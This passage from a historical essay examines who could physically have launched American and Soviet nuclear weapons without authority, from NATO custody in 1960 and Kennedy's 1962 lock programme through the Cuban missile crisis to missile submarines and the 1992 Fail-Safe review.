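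Officials disagreed about whether the United States still possessed a bomb in this position. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that loading it onto an allied aircraft already amounted to joint possession. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the committee, was prepared to accept that an aircraft on the ground was like a storage bunker with a soldier outside, but he said American custody ended at take-off. The State and Defense Departments maintained that the arrangement was lawful throughout, since the president could permit take-off when an attack was imminent. Holifield's distinction is the most useful for working out who could have started a nuclear war, because an American could at least try to stop the pilot on the ground, but there was very little anyone could do after take-off.

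### What the Joint Committee found in 1960

In late 1960 Holifield led a group from the committee, accompanied by Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, around 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Agnew later described an alert aircraft on a runway in Germany or Turkey, loaded with nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* retells the story and says its exact details are hazy.

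The anecdote is inconsistent about the country, but the Pentagon's own description of the alert gives it some support. Allied aircraft stood on runways with American bombs attached, and the procedures relied on American guards to keep them there. A pilot in one of these aircraft had launch capability but no launch authority. He was also more dangerous than most of the air-defence crews in North America, because his bomb was meant for a target in the Soviet bloc.

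The committee's report also recommended better protection of missiles against rifle fire, more reliable communications, more bomb-disposal staff and a coded lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. It accused the Defense Department of misleading Congress. In 1958 officials had testified that the nuclear parts of weapons would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles that carried them. Two years later the military put complete weapons on allied aircraft without telling the committee, which doubted that this was legal.

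The committee had a stake in the matter, because secret agreements between armed forces bypassed its right to review nuclear cooperation with other countries. State Department officials privately thought that its members had found what they had hoped to find. But its critics mostly disputed its view of what the law required, more than its account of what was on the runways. The Pentagon's historians later wrote that the report seemed to confirm the new administration's fears that the "nuclear genie" was almost out of the bottle.

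A later letter from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy confirms that Kennedy's administration had the report by February 1961. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and McGeorge Bundy stopped further deliveries for allied forces until there were plans to fit locks. On 7 February the AEC's acting chairman told Kennedy that the commission was holding back the weapons Eisenhower had released four days before leaving office. In May the AEC sent the White House a history of civilian custody. Sam Belk, an aide, passed on a short version in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. He thought the history was a "rather poor way" of saying that the AEC should keep the weapons. Five days later Kennedy let the deliveries to American forces go ahead.

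In April Kennedy had also approved a new NATO policy, based on a review led by the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. It called for quickly securing weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. Local commanders were not to fire nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or someone to whom he had delegated it. Because it allowed for delegated authority, the policy was compatible with Eisenhower's predelegations.

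The Berlin crisis that summer made guarding these weapons more urgent. A task force under General Earle Partridge, the former head of continental air defence, carried out the review. The group judged that the weapons under American control were adequately safe but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the group had not really focused on security, according to an archive summary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

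### What a coded lock does

Meanwhile, engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, were developing a lock for the weapon itself. They called it a Prescribed Action Link, then changed the first word to "Permissive", which sounded less restrictive to the military. A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts arming, so that the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion until someone enters the right code. A guard or pilot can still have complete physical control of the weapon, but he no longer has launch capability without the code.

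The first electromechanical PALs each accepted a single four-digit code. Later versions let aircrew enter the code from the cockpit. By the 1970s, when the Lance missile entered service, a newer lock used six-digit codes and shut itself down after a limited number of wrong entries. The two extra digits raised the number of possible codes from 10,000 to a million, but the limit on tries did more to prevent guessing. The lock also accepted any of several codes, so a headquarters could release one group of weapons while the rest stayed locked. Many shells, mines and short-range rockets had only a mechanical combination lock.

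A PAL stops only people who lack the code. If a headquarters in Germany holds the codes, its staff can unlock the weapons without the president's approval. If field units receive the codes during a crisis, they regain the launch capability they had before the locks were installed, at the time when a mistake is most likely. Predelegation made it difficult to keep the codes only in Washington, because a commander who had lost contact with the president could use his advance authority over a locked weapon only if he already had access to the code.

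### The decision of June 1962

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what it would take to fit locks to the weapons in Europe. Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962, which accompanies the order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), began with four purposes a lock might serve. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, or prevent American or allied forces from firing without authority in a tense crisis or in battle. The hardest purpose was to keep a weapon useless even after an organised group or a foreign government had seized it.

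Wiesner thought existing precautions gave some protection against a deranged individual. He did not think any available lock could fully protect a seized weapon, which would need a way to destroy itself if its captors tampered with it. The equipment left "something to be desired", but it was good enough to install in a hurry. He gave Kennedy five options, each wider than the last.

| Option | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
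|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | As III, plus weapons for US forces in NATO, except US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
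| V | As IV, plus US systems in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the fifth option. Locking only allied weapons would have met the legal objection to foreign possession and cost less than half as much. By including American forces, Kennedy treated his own officers as a possible source of unauthorised use too. This mattered more for the number of people who could launch a weapon, because American crews held many of the weapons in Europe.

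Under the programme, the safeguard depended on the weapon. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs were to have the electromechanical device. Some bombs could not take it without major changes, so a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. For short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, the plug would stay in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner had no specific equipment to propose for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon whose small size and likely position far forward presented "a particularly difficult problem".

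### Objections and slow installation

The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given what the forces had to be able to do with them. Another worry was that hastily developed hardware might make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the mechanism was simple and that by then people generally agreed it would not reduce reliability. The serious risk was that the code might not arrive. He replied that any headquarters able to transmit an order to fire could transmit a code with it.

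If even that seemed too risky, Wiesner added, the president could let the American custodian in the field hold the combination, which would leave the White House with the same readiness and control as before. He meant this as reassurance, but it made the protection reversible. The number of people a lock restrained depended on who held the combination, and commanders could change that without touching a weapon.

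In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, as the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. Even so, it ran late. In July 1964, a month before the last locks were due, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy about modified installation on various weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. On 1 June 1965, at least nine months after the deadline for Kennedy's widest option, Johnson was still ordering locks for weapons in continental Europe "at the earliest practicable date", with those on alert first.

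The United States kept sending nuclear weapons to Western Europe without waiting for locks to be fitted. McNamara told NATO's defence ministers that by the middle of May 1965 the region held more than 5,900 American nuclear weapons: 1,240 bombs, 2,400 tactical missiles, 975 artillery projectiles, 990 air-defence weapons and 340 atomic demolition munitions, which are nuclear mines. About 1,800 more were to follow within a year. He said the total would then be about twice the level of January 1961, which implies somewhat under 4,000 when Kennedy took office. McNamara meant the figures to reassure allies who feared that Washington was losing interest in defending them with nuclear weapons.

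Johnson was less comfortable with the growth. When he approved the dispersal plan of June 1964, he warned that excessive stocks abroad could make a nuclear accident, and possibly a war, more likely. On 24 May 1965 McNamara said that he had deferred further shipments of nuclear mines to Europe, but deliveries already under way continued for another five weeks, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

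Weapons in Europe got locks first because an ally or a forward unit there might seize or misuse one. Kennedy's order did not cover the long-range missiles and bombers based in the United States, and American missile submarines went to sea without such locks. The Pentagon considered locks for the Minuteman, the land-based intercontinental missile that entered service in 1962. In August 1963 officials put off a decision until they had a feasibility report, according to the summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). What happened to the Minuteman after that is still disputed.

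### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a researcher on nuclear command. Blair (2004), *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, recounts a conversation in which McNamara told him he had believed in the 1960s that the missiles' locks were in place and working. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but kept the code at 00000000 until 1977, so that a missing code could never delay a launch.

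The claim attracted little attention until 2013, when it spread widely online and Congress asked the Pentagon to explain. The Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable, or unlock, a Minuteman (quoted in Commonplace Facts, 2020). It also said that, under current procedure, a crew must first enable the missile, and two separate launch control centres must then command it to fire, using codes that neither of them stores.

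Blair (2015) responded by restating his claim more precisely. Before 1977, he said, a panel in each underground launch centre had to be set to eight zeros before the crew turned their keys. The crews knew this, and the missiles would not accept a launch command with any other setting. He also cited an unclassified Minuteman technical manual for crews. According to the manual, as quoted by IFLScience, the code switches would normally be set at 00000000.

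The manual is the strongest evidence on either side. It makes it hard to believe that Blair invented or misremembered the zeros, and it matches what he would have seen at work every day. But it does not by itself prove that the zeros were an unlock code. They might have been the resting position of a panel that the Air Force was not using, in which case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. The main evidence that the missile would not launch at any other setting is Blair's word, although he had the training to know.

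His direct experience also covers only part of the period. According to the National Park Service, he served from 1972 to 1974 in a centre that controlled 10 Minuteman II missiles and was a backup for 40 more. His account of the later 1960s and of the change in 1977 must rest on other people or on documents. The Pentagon had still not decided on locks in August 1963, so the zeros cannot date from the missile's first year in service, although popular versions of the story sometimes suggest they do.

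The Air Force's evidence is weaker. It describes current procedure, which has no bearing on what crews did in 1973. The Air Force denies the eight zeros but does not say that crews at that time needed a secret code from a higher headquarters to launch. The lock would not have stopped the crews from launching, whether the zeros were a code that every crew knew or the resting position of an unused panel.

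A launch still required two officers to turn their keys together, and if the rule about a second launch centre already applied, at least four had to cooperate. Blair's evidence therefore supports the claim that small groups of Minuteman officers could probably have launched without a code from above while he served. It does not support the popular version, in which anyone who guessed eight zeros could have started a war. From 1977, under the system that IFLScience describes, crews had to get the codes from a higher authority.

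## The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles and almost 43,000 troops to Cuba. American aircraft photographed the missile sites in mid-October. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on October 28. According to Kristensen and Norris's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready for use at the peak of the crisis, and the Soviet Union had 300 to 500.

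Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, counts weapons that were ready to use if the proper orders came. Some of the people holding them could also have fired them without orders. Kennedy had ordered locks for the weapons in Europe only four months earlier, Eisenhower's instructions to commanders were still in force, and both sides were moving units into the field. Glaeser (2025) argues that this shift from peacetime routine to crisis deployment quickly created command-and-control problems for both leaders. Veterans and historians from both countries have since compared memories and published many of the orders, so we can now work out in some detail who held what on Saturday 27 October, the most dangerous day.

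### The tactical weapons in Cuba

Kennedy's main concern was the R-12, a medium-range missile that could reach Washington. By 27 October the Soviet missile division in Cuba could fire from all 24 of its R-12 launchers. American intelligence did not know that the Soviet force also had tactical nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2013) puts their number at 98:

- 80 warheads for the FKR-1, a cruise missile with a range of about 180 kilometres
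- 12 warheads for the Luna, a short-range battlefield rocket
- 6 bombs for Il-28 bombers

The original plan in May included only the cruise missiles. Khrushchev added the Lunas and the bombs in September, but turned down a Defence Ministry proposal for 18 more short-range missiles. The figures match a withdrawal order of 20 November from the defence minister, Malinovsky (1962). Not all 98 warheads were ashore on 27 October, because troops working at night were still unloading some of the cruise missile warheads from the ship *Aleksandrovsk*.

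American planners saw a Luna launcher in photographs from 25 October but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. They mistook the FKR-1, which could have destroyed the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, for a conventional coastal-defence missile. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, he would not have known that the defenders had nuclear warheads for both weapons.

The warheads were stored apart from the missiles, in the care of Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov's unit. According to his memoir, published by the National Security Archive, the unit had received its original orders from the Moscow directorate responsible for all Soviet warheads. This arrangement somewhat resembled early American custody, but Beloborodov's men were soldiers on an island that expected an invasion.

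Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, found that the weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards against unauthorised use, though the commander would still have needed the cooperation of troops throughout the chain of command. The National Security Archive agrees that local commanders were able to fire the tactical weapons, but believes they could not have launched the R-12s without codes from Moscow. Both could be right if the codes only proved that an order was genuine and did not physically unlock the missiles. In that case, preventing an unauthorised R-12 launch would also have depended on the crews' discipline.

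### What Pliyev was allowed to do

General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that Pliyev had authority to use the tactical weapons if American forces landed. This shocked Robert McNamara, who was in the audience.

Gribkov produced a draft order, dated 8 September 1962, that would have let commanders in Cuba decide to use tactical nuclear weapons if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. Malinovsky never signed it. Gribkov maintained that Malinovsky had given the same instructions orally before the commanders left, and many of the commanders later said they had received them.

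Kramer rejects this, writing that Pliyev never had authority during the crisis to order the use of a nuclear weapon, or even to have the warheads released from storage. He reads the draft as evidence that Malinovsky considered predelegation and decided against it. The draft was also narrower than Gribkov's account suggests, since it required every other means of defence to have proved insufficient.

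For the period of the crisis itself, the cables from Moscow support Kramer's position. On 22 October Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with Soviet and Cuban forces, but excluded the missile division and all the nuclear warheads. On 26 October Pliyev reported that Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike. Pliyev also reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him order tactical missiles prepared for launch if American troops invaded. The Soviet leadership refused both requests.

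Sources disagree about when Moscow first issued an explicit ban. Kramer says that cables of 22 and 25 October "categorically" prohibited any nuclear use without Moscow's authorisation. The National Security Archive describes the 25 October cable as an order about warheads still aboard the *Aleksandrovsk*, and dates the categorical ban on using tactical weapons to 27 October. The 27 October order could have been part of the reply to Pliyev's request.

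The Archive treats the ban as indirect support for Gribkov, because it suggests that Khrushchev and his colleagues feared the commanders believed they could fire. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Sergey Radchenko offers a simpler explanation. The Soviet armed forces had never done anything like this and had no set procedures, so Moscow kept repeating its orders. He concludes that Pliyev "probably" had no predelegated authority, and stresses how much depends on that word. In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted by Current (2023), he and Vladislav Zubok say it is doubtful that local commanders had authority over the tactical weapons, and now clear that they had none over the missiles aimed at the United States.

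Pliyev's request for launch authority on 26 October is probably the best evidence that he did not have it. He would have had little reason to ask unless he believed that he had never been given the authority or that the cable of 22 October had taken it away. Gribkov may therefore be right that Pliyev had the authority in September, but by 27 October he was able to launch and not authorized to do so.

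It is much less certain that he would have obeyed during an invasion. The Archive concludes that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing. On 27 October Soviet air-defence troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Khrushchev mistakenly thought Castro had ordered the shootdown. If officers broke their rules to shoot down a single unarmed aircraft, troops about to be overrun might have ignored a cable from Moscow.

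Castro came fairly close to obtaining nuclear weapons. Before the crisis, Khrushchev had seriously considered giving him direct command of Soviet forces in Cuba, including the Lunas and the Il-28s. In early November Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana, proposed gradually transferring the remaining weapons to the Cuban army, and Moscow approved. Mikoyan changed his mind after two weeks of arguments with Castro. On 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had most likely invented, forbade such transfers. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

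### The submarines' orders

Four Soviet diesel submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, left the Kola Peninsula on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, with a yield of about 15 kilotons, and a special officer to look after it. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes.

Accounts of the captains' orders conflict. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compares two books based on interviews with the submariners. According to the Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi, a captain could fire the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from the defence minister. In the other book, by the retired American officer Peter Huchthausen, admirals tell the captains orally that they may use it if attacked, but a captain later opens written instructions that match Mozgovoi's account. Drent finds the oral version less credible, partly because Huchthausen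 presents it in imagined dialogue. The National Security Archive (2012), however, accepts that the captains received oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

If the Archive is right, the four captains had a form of predelegated authority, and each would have had to judge for himself whether the condition had been met. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that a fifth submarine, B-75, had two nuclear torpedoes and orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if they were attacked. Moscow recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade.

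The special officer assigned to the nuclear torpedo may have been a real check on its use. Burr and Blanton retell Huchthausen's story that Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130 ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges around him. The officer warned him that the nuclear torpedo could not be armed without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did", and had only wanted to impress the political officer, the Communist Party's representative on board.

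### B-59 on 27 October

An American patrol aircraft spotted B-59 on the surface about 350 miles southwest of Bermuda on the evening of 25 October. Early on the 27th, an aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* found it again with sonar buoys. Aircraft, helicopters and eventually three destroyers closed in and dropped practice depth charges, about the size of hand grenades, to signal the submarine to surface.

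The United States had told the Soviet government what the signaling charges meant. Drent believes the message reached B-59 in a radio broadcast from Moscow, but surviving captains have said they never received it. John Peterson, an American officer who joined the hunt, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the crew below.

Captain Valentin Savitsky had no contact with Moscow. A submarine had to come up and raise an antenna at a fixed time, in daylight, to receive the daily broadcast. Sending a message was harder, and the captain of B-36 needed 48 attempts to get one report through. The crews picked up what news they could from American public radio, and it was alarming.

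*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* is the best-known account of what happened next. Orlov, who was 25, led a group on board that intercepted radio signals. He recalled that the batteries were nearly flat and only the emergency lighting worked. It was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, carbon dioxide had reached a dangerous level, and men were fainting. After about four hours of this, something exploded near the hull with much more force than the earlier charges.

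According to Orlov, Savitsky was exhausted and furious that he couldn't reach the General Staff. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to prepare it. "Maybe the war has already started up there", he shouted, and said that he and his crew would die but would sink them all. Then he controlled his anger and talked to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer. After that he decided to surface.

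B-59 surfaced at about nine that evening, according to an officer of the destroyer *Cony* writing in Task & Purpose. Crewmen came out of the hatches and took off their soaked uniforms. The American ships lit the submarine with searchlights, and aircraft repeatedly flew low over it.

Other witnesses place the worst moment after the submarine surfaced. According to the National Security Archive's 2022 account, Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, said in 2012 that the lights and noise convinced Savitsky that he was under attack and that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow ladder down. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. In this version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

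Ketov was on a different submarine, so his account is second-hand. But two officers from B-59 support much of it: Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of its torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, who worked in navigation. According to Peace News's summary of work by the historian Serhii Plokhy, they remembered two crises, one under water, as in Orlov's account, and a second on the surface. By then, *Cony*'s captain was having an apology flashed for the behaviour of an American aircraft, and Arkhipov read it in time.

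### What is in dispute

*Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997) describes the surfacing but describes no order about the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov said that aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells. The searchlights blinded Savitsky so badly that he "physically could not give any orders", and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that a captain might instinctively have dived at the first shots, and that nobody on board would then have doubted that they were at war.

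Of the witnesses who spoke publicly, only Arkhipov had been on the tower with Savitsky, but he had reasons to leave things out. He was angry about a 1995 newspaper article on the torpedo, which he regarded as part of a campaign to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The brigade's report of December 1962, which he probably drafted, did not mention any incident on B-59 either. His hypothetical about the dive is close to what Ketov said actually happened, and the Archive interprets it as implicit confirmation.

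The gunfire is doubtful. Drent points out that Tracker aircraft from the *Randolph* carried no machine guns and that their crews' reports do not mention firing. Other accounts attribute it to a Neptune, a larger patrol aircraft. Gary Slaughter, the officer who signalled to B-59 from *Cony*, remembered a Neptune dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs. Flashes and bangs at such close range could easily have seemed like gunfire to men who had just surfaced after two days of pursuit.

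It is also unclear whose consent Savitsky needed. Popular versions, such as Arms Control Wonk (2010), describe a vote of three officers in which Arkhipov cast the only "no". Orlov described a consultation and did not mention a vote. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive has said that two other officers had to confirm the captain's order. Arkhipov could not override the rules or, by most accounts, Savitsky's command of his own ship, but as the brigade's chief of staff he was hard for Savitsky to ignore.

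Savitsky died before he could give his own account. In 2002 the other submarine captains did not believe that he would have given such an order, although Ketov later said that he had. Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts make it likely that he called for the torpedo at least once. Even so, preparing a torpedo falls short of firing it, and Radchenko quotes another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war resulting from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". Orlov thought an accident was the greater danger, because exhausted men were handling failing machinery. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions at sea might more than once have led captains to consider using nuclear weapons.

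A nuclear explosion among the American ships would have been much more likely to start a war than most unauthorised launches. It would have killed many sailors, hours after the U-2 was shot down and while Kennedy was threatening to invade Cuba. Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. American carriers already had nuclear depth charges on board.

### Interceptors with one pilot

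The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American side of the crisis in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified military histories and interviews. He wanted to know whether well-run organisations could prevent serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and he found far more near misses than appeared in official accounts.

On 22 October the Air Force sent 161 nuclear-armed air-defence interceptors to 16 other airfields so that a Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Many were single-seat F-106s. Guards and technicians could enforce the two-person rule before take-off, but in the air the pilot was alone with a weapon that had no coded lock, and he could fire it himself.

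Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the base fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, because of faulty wiring, the alarm instead set off the signal for interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun and started down the runway with their nuclear weapons. An officer drove out with his lights flashing and stopped them.

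The most dangerous case came on 27 October. Major Charles Maultsby, flying a U-2 to collect air samples near the North Pole, got lost and strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to catch him, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to bring him home. The F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, according to both Sagan and the National Security Archive. Sagan found that ground crews had fitted them in place of conventional missiles when the forces went to a higher state of alert. The F-102 has one seat, so the pilot's discipline was the only remaining control over these missiles.

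Eisenhower justified advance authority in air defence on the assumption that any mistake would happen over or near North America. That assumption did not hold for a fight with Soviet fighters near the Soviet coast, and his authorisation did not obviously cover such a fight. Maultsby glided back to Alaska, and the two groups of fighters never met.

Sagan also found lapses with long-range missiles. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews were putting nuclear warheads on Atlas missiles when they launched another Atlas on a test flight scheduled before the crisis, which nobody in Washington had reconsidered. At Malmstrom in Montana, technicians rushed the first Minuteman missile into service on 26 October before its normal safeguards were ready. They kept all the launch equipment and codes together, and Sagan concluded that for a time one person could physically have launched the missile.

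### Who could have fired on 27 October

The table separates the permission each person needed under the rules from the help he needed in practice. It also includes the allied pilots on alert in Europe and the American B-52 crews who kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

| Who | Weapon | Whose permission he needed | Whose help he needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | The American arsenal | Nobody's | Officers to send the order and crews to carry it out |
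| Khrushchev | The Soviet arsenal | Uncertain; he discussed nuclear use in Cuba with the party leadership | Officers to send the order and crews to carry it out |
| An American theatre commander | The weapons in his command | The president's, except in the emergencies Eisenhower had listed | His staff and crews |
| General Pliyev | Up to 98 tactical weapons | Moscow's | Beloborodov's warhead unit and the launch or bomber crews |
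| The missile division in Cuba | R-12 missiles on 24 launchers | Moscow's | The warhead unit, launch crews and probably whoever held the codes in Moscow |
| Captain Savitsky | One nuclear torpedo | Moscow's, or possibly nobody's outside the submarine if an attack holed the hull | The torpedo's special officer and the crew, and probably Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| A B-52 crew in the air | Several thermonuclear bombs | The president's | One another's |
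| An allied pilot on alert in Europe | One American bomb | The United States' and his own government's | Nobody's, if he got past the American guard |
| An F-102 or F-106 pilot in the air | Nuclear air-to-air weapons | His air-defence commander's, under the rules for hostile aircraft | Nobody's |
| An officer at Malmstrom | One Minuteman missile | The president's | Possibly nobody's |

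## Missile submarines and their crews, 1960 to today

B-59 had one nuclear torpedo. An American Trident submarine of the late 1980s could carry 192 warheads on 24 ballistic missiles, and its crew, like B-59's, could have fired them without a code from shore. The United States sent its first ballistic missile submarines on patrol in 1960, and the Navy built 41 of them in ten years, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. Until the 1990s, no American missile submarine had a lock that only a higher authority could open, and Britain's submarines still have none. An unauthorised salvo from one of these submarines could have destroyed dozens of cities, so a nuclear reply would have been almost certain.

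### Why submarines went without locks

Seawater blocks most radio signals. In the late 1980s, the U.S. Naval Institute published two articles side by side with opposing views on how much this mattered. Kelley, who worked for a defence contractor, thought poor communications were the submarine's hidden flaw. Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, a retired submariner, thought the problem was largely a myth.

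A submerged missile submarine could receive very low frequency broadcasts by trailing an antenna near the surface, since the signals reach down only about 30 feet. It could also raise a mast and use ordinary radio, but transmitting might give away its position, so submarines on patrol listened and did not answer. Submarines travelling to and from their patrol areas used to stop and listen only every eight hours or so. In the late 1980s the Navy added extremely low frequency transmitters, whose signals reached normal operating depths but were too slow to carry a launch order. The Navy used them mainly to tell crews to come up and listen.

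McNamara later said that submarines did not get locks when other weapons did because boats deep underwater were hard to reach, and the transmission of an unlocking code "might conceivably be broken off." The submarine force was meant to survive an attack that destroyed everything else. If a decapitation strike killed the people who held the codes, locks would have left the surviving missiles useless, and an enemy who knew this would have had more reason to attempt such a strike. Submarines also lacked the features that had made weapons in Europe so worrying, since they had no foreign pilots aboard and enemy troops were unlikely to overrun them.

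The argument from decapitation is weaker than it looks, because under American rules a crew that heard nothing from shore was not supposed to fire. A lock would not have stopped such a crew from doing anything it was allowed to do. It would have blocked a legitimate launch only if the order arrived without the code, for example from a surviving commander who did not have it. Wiesner's answer of 1962, that the code can be sent with the order, applies here too.

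The Navy's confidence in its communications made the exemption harder to defend. Holland wrote that a submarine on alert was in constant contact with the national command system and began to receive a launch message before the land-based missile crews did. He also thought it virtually impossible to "behead" the United States, because power would pass reliably to a legitimate successor. If he was right on both points, a code would have reached the submarines about as surely as the order itself. Kelley noticed the tension and argued that the Navy had enough trouble with its communications to ask for an exemption from a critical protection of the president's authority.

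### How an American crew launches its missiles

The Navy described its safeguards in two unclassified memos, dated 1984 and 1986. John Weinstein, a Navy Department official, quoted the first and summarised the second in an article for the Naval Submarine League, an association that supports the submarine force. Before the 1990s a launch went roughly as follows.

When an emergency action message arrived, a team of two checked that it was genuine, and the captain and the executive officer (the second in command) each checked it separately. The team then worked out which missiles the message authorized them to launch, and the captain and executive officer verified that too. Finally, the captain and the weapons officer confirmed that the fire-control system had assigned the right targets.

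Only a two-person team could get the keys to the fire-control system. The captain had the key to the launchers, and the weapons officer had the key that fired the missiles. The captain and executive officer also had to give the crew separate launch authorisations using set wording, and the captain could stop the process at any point. Sagalyn (2015) watched a drill aboard the USS *Pennsylvania* that simulated three launches, and described it in *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*. The weapons officer held the trigger, which looked like a black joystick.

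An unauthorised launch needed the agreement of at least five people: the captain, the executive officer, the weapons officer and the two members of the team. If one pair checked messages and another held the fire-control keys, the number was seven. At a reasonable guess, another ten to twenty people would have had to bring the boat to launch depth, hold it steady and prepare the missiles, and most of the crew would have known that a launch was under way.

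The second group could have taken part without knowing that the order was false. A sailor at the diving controls had no way to check a message. If the captain and executive officer announced that an order was valid, he would probably have done what he had practised. It would have been much harder to deceive the officers who checked the message against the codes, so five to seven is the better estimate of how many people had to choose to break the rules.

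Five officers on the same submarine would not have decided independently, because they get the same news, or none, and live under the captain's authority for weeks. A shared mistake was far more likely than five separate decisions to commit mass murder. Such a mistake could have happened if every broadcast had stopped during a severe crisis and the officers had concluded together that their country had been destroyed.

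### The Navy's case and the critics' reply

In the 1984 memo, the chief of naval operations said that "under no circumstances" could a submarine commander arm and fire nuclear weapons without specific authorisation from the president or his successor. He cited the separate checks and keys, and the screening, training and continuous monitoring of everyone involved. By Weinstein's account, the 1986 memo went further and described measures that would prevent any person or group from releasing a weapon. Weinstein treated the idea that these procedures were inadequate as a "myth".

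Navy testimony undercut the claim about groups. In 1985 Commodore Theodore Lewin, who directed the Navy's strategic submarine division, told Congress that a launch without a presidential command was "procedurally" impossible. When questioned, he confirmed that the machinery itself did not require a presidential unlock.

Kelley concluded from this exchange that a submarine crew acting together had the physical ability to start a third world war. He did not think that a mad captain could do so alone, or that American policy let crews fire as they saw fit. The Navy had a good answer to the fear of a mad captain, since he would have needed the help of several officers who each had reason to stop him. But every key and every person the Navy listed was aboard the submarine, so it had no comparable answer to the fear of a crew that agreed to fire.

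### The lock of the 1990s

At the end of the Cold War, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney set up a committee to re-examine these safeguards. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. In 1992 it produced the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction report, much of which is still classified. The best short guide is the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group. The committee had to judge whether coded locks on sea-based weapons were desirable and feasible. It found that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, which greatly weakened the old argument against locks.

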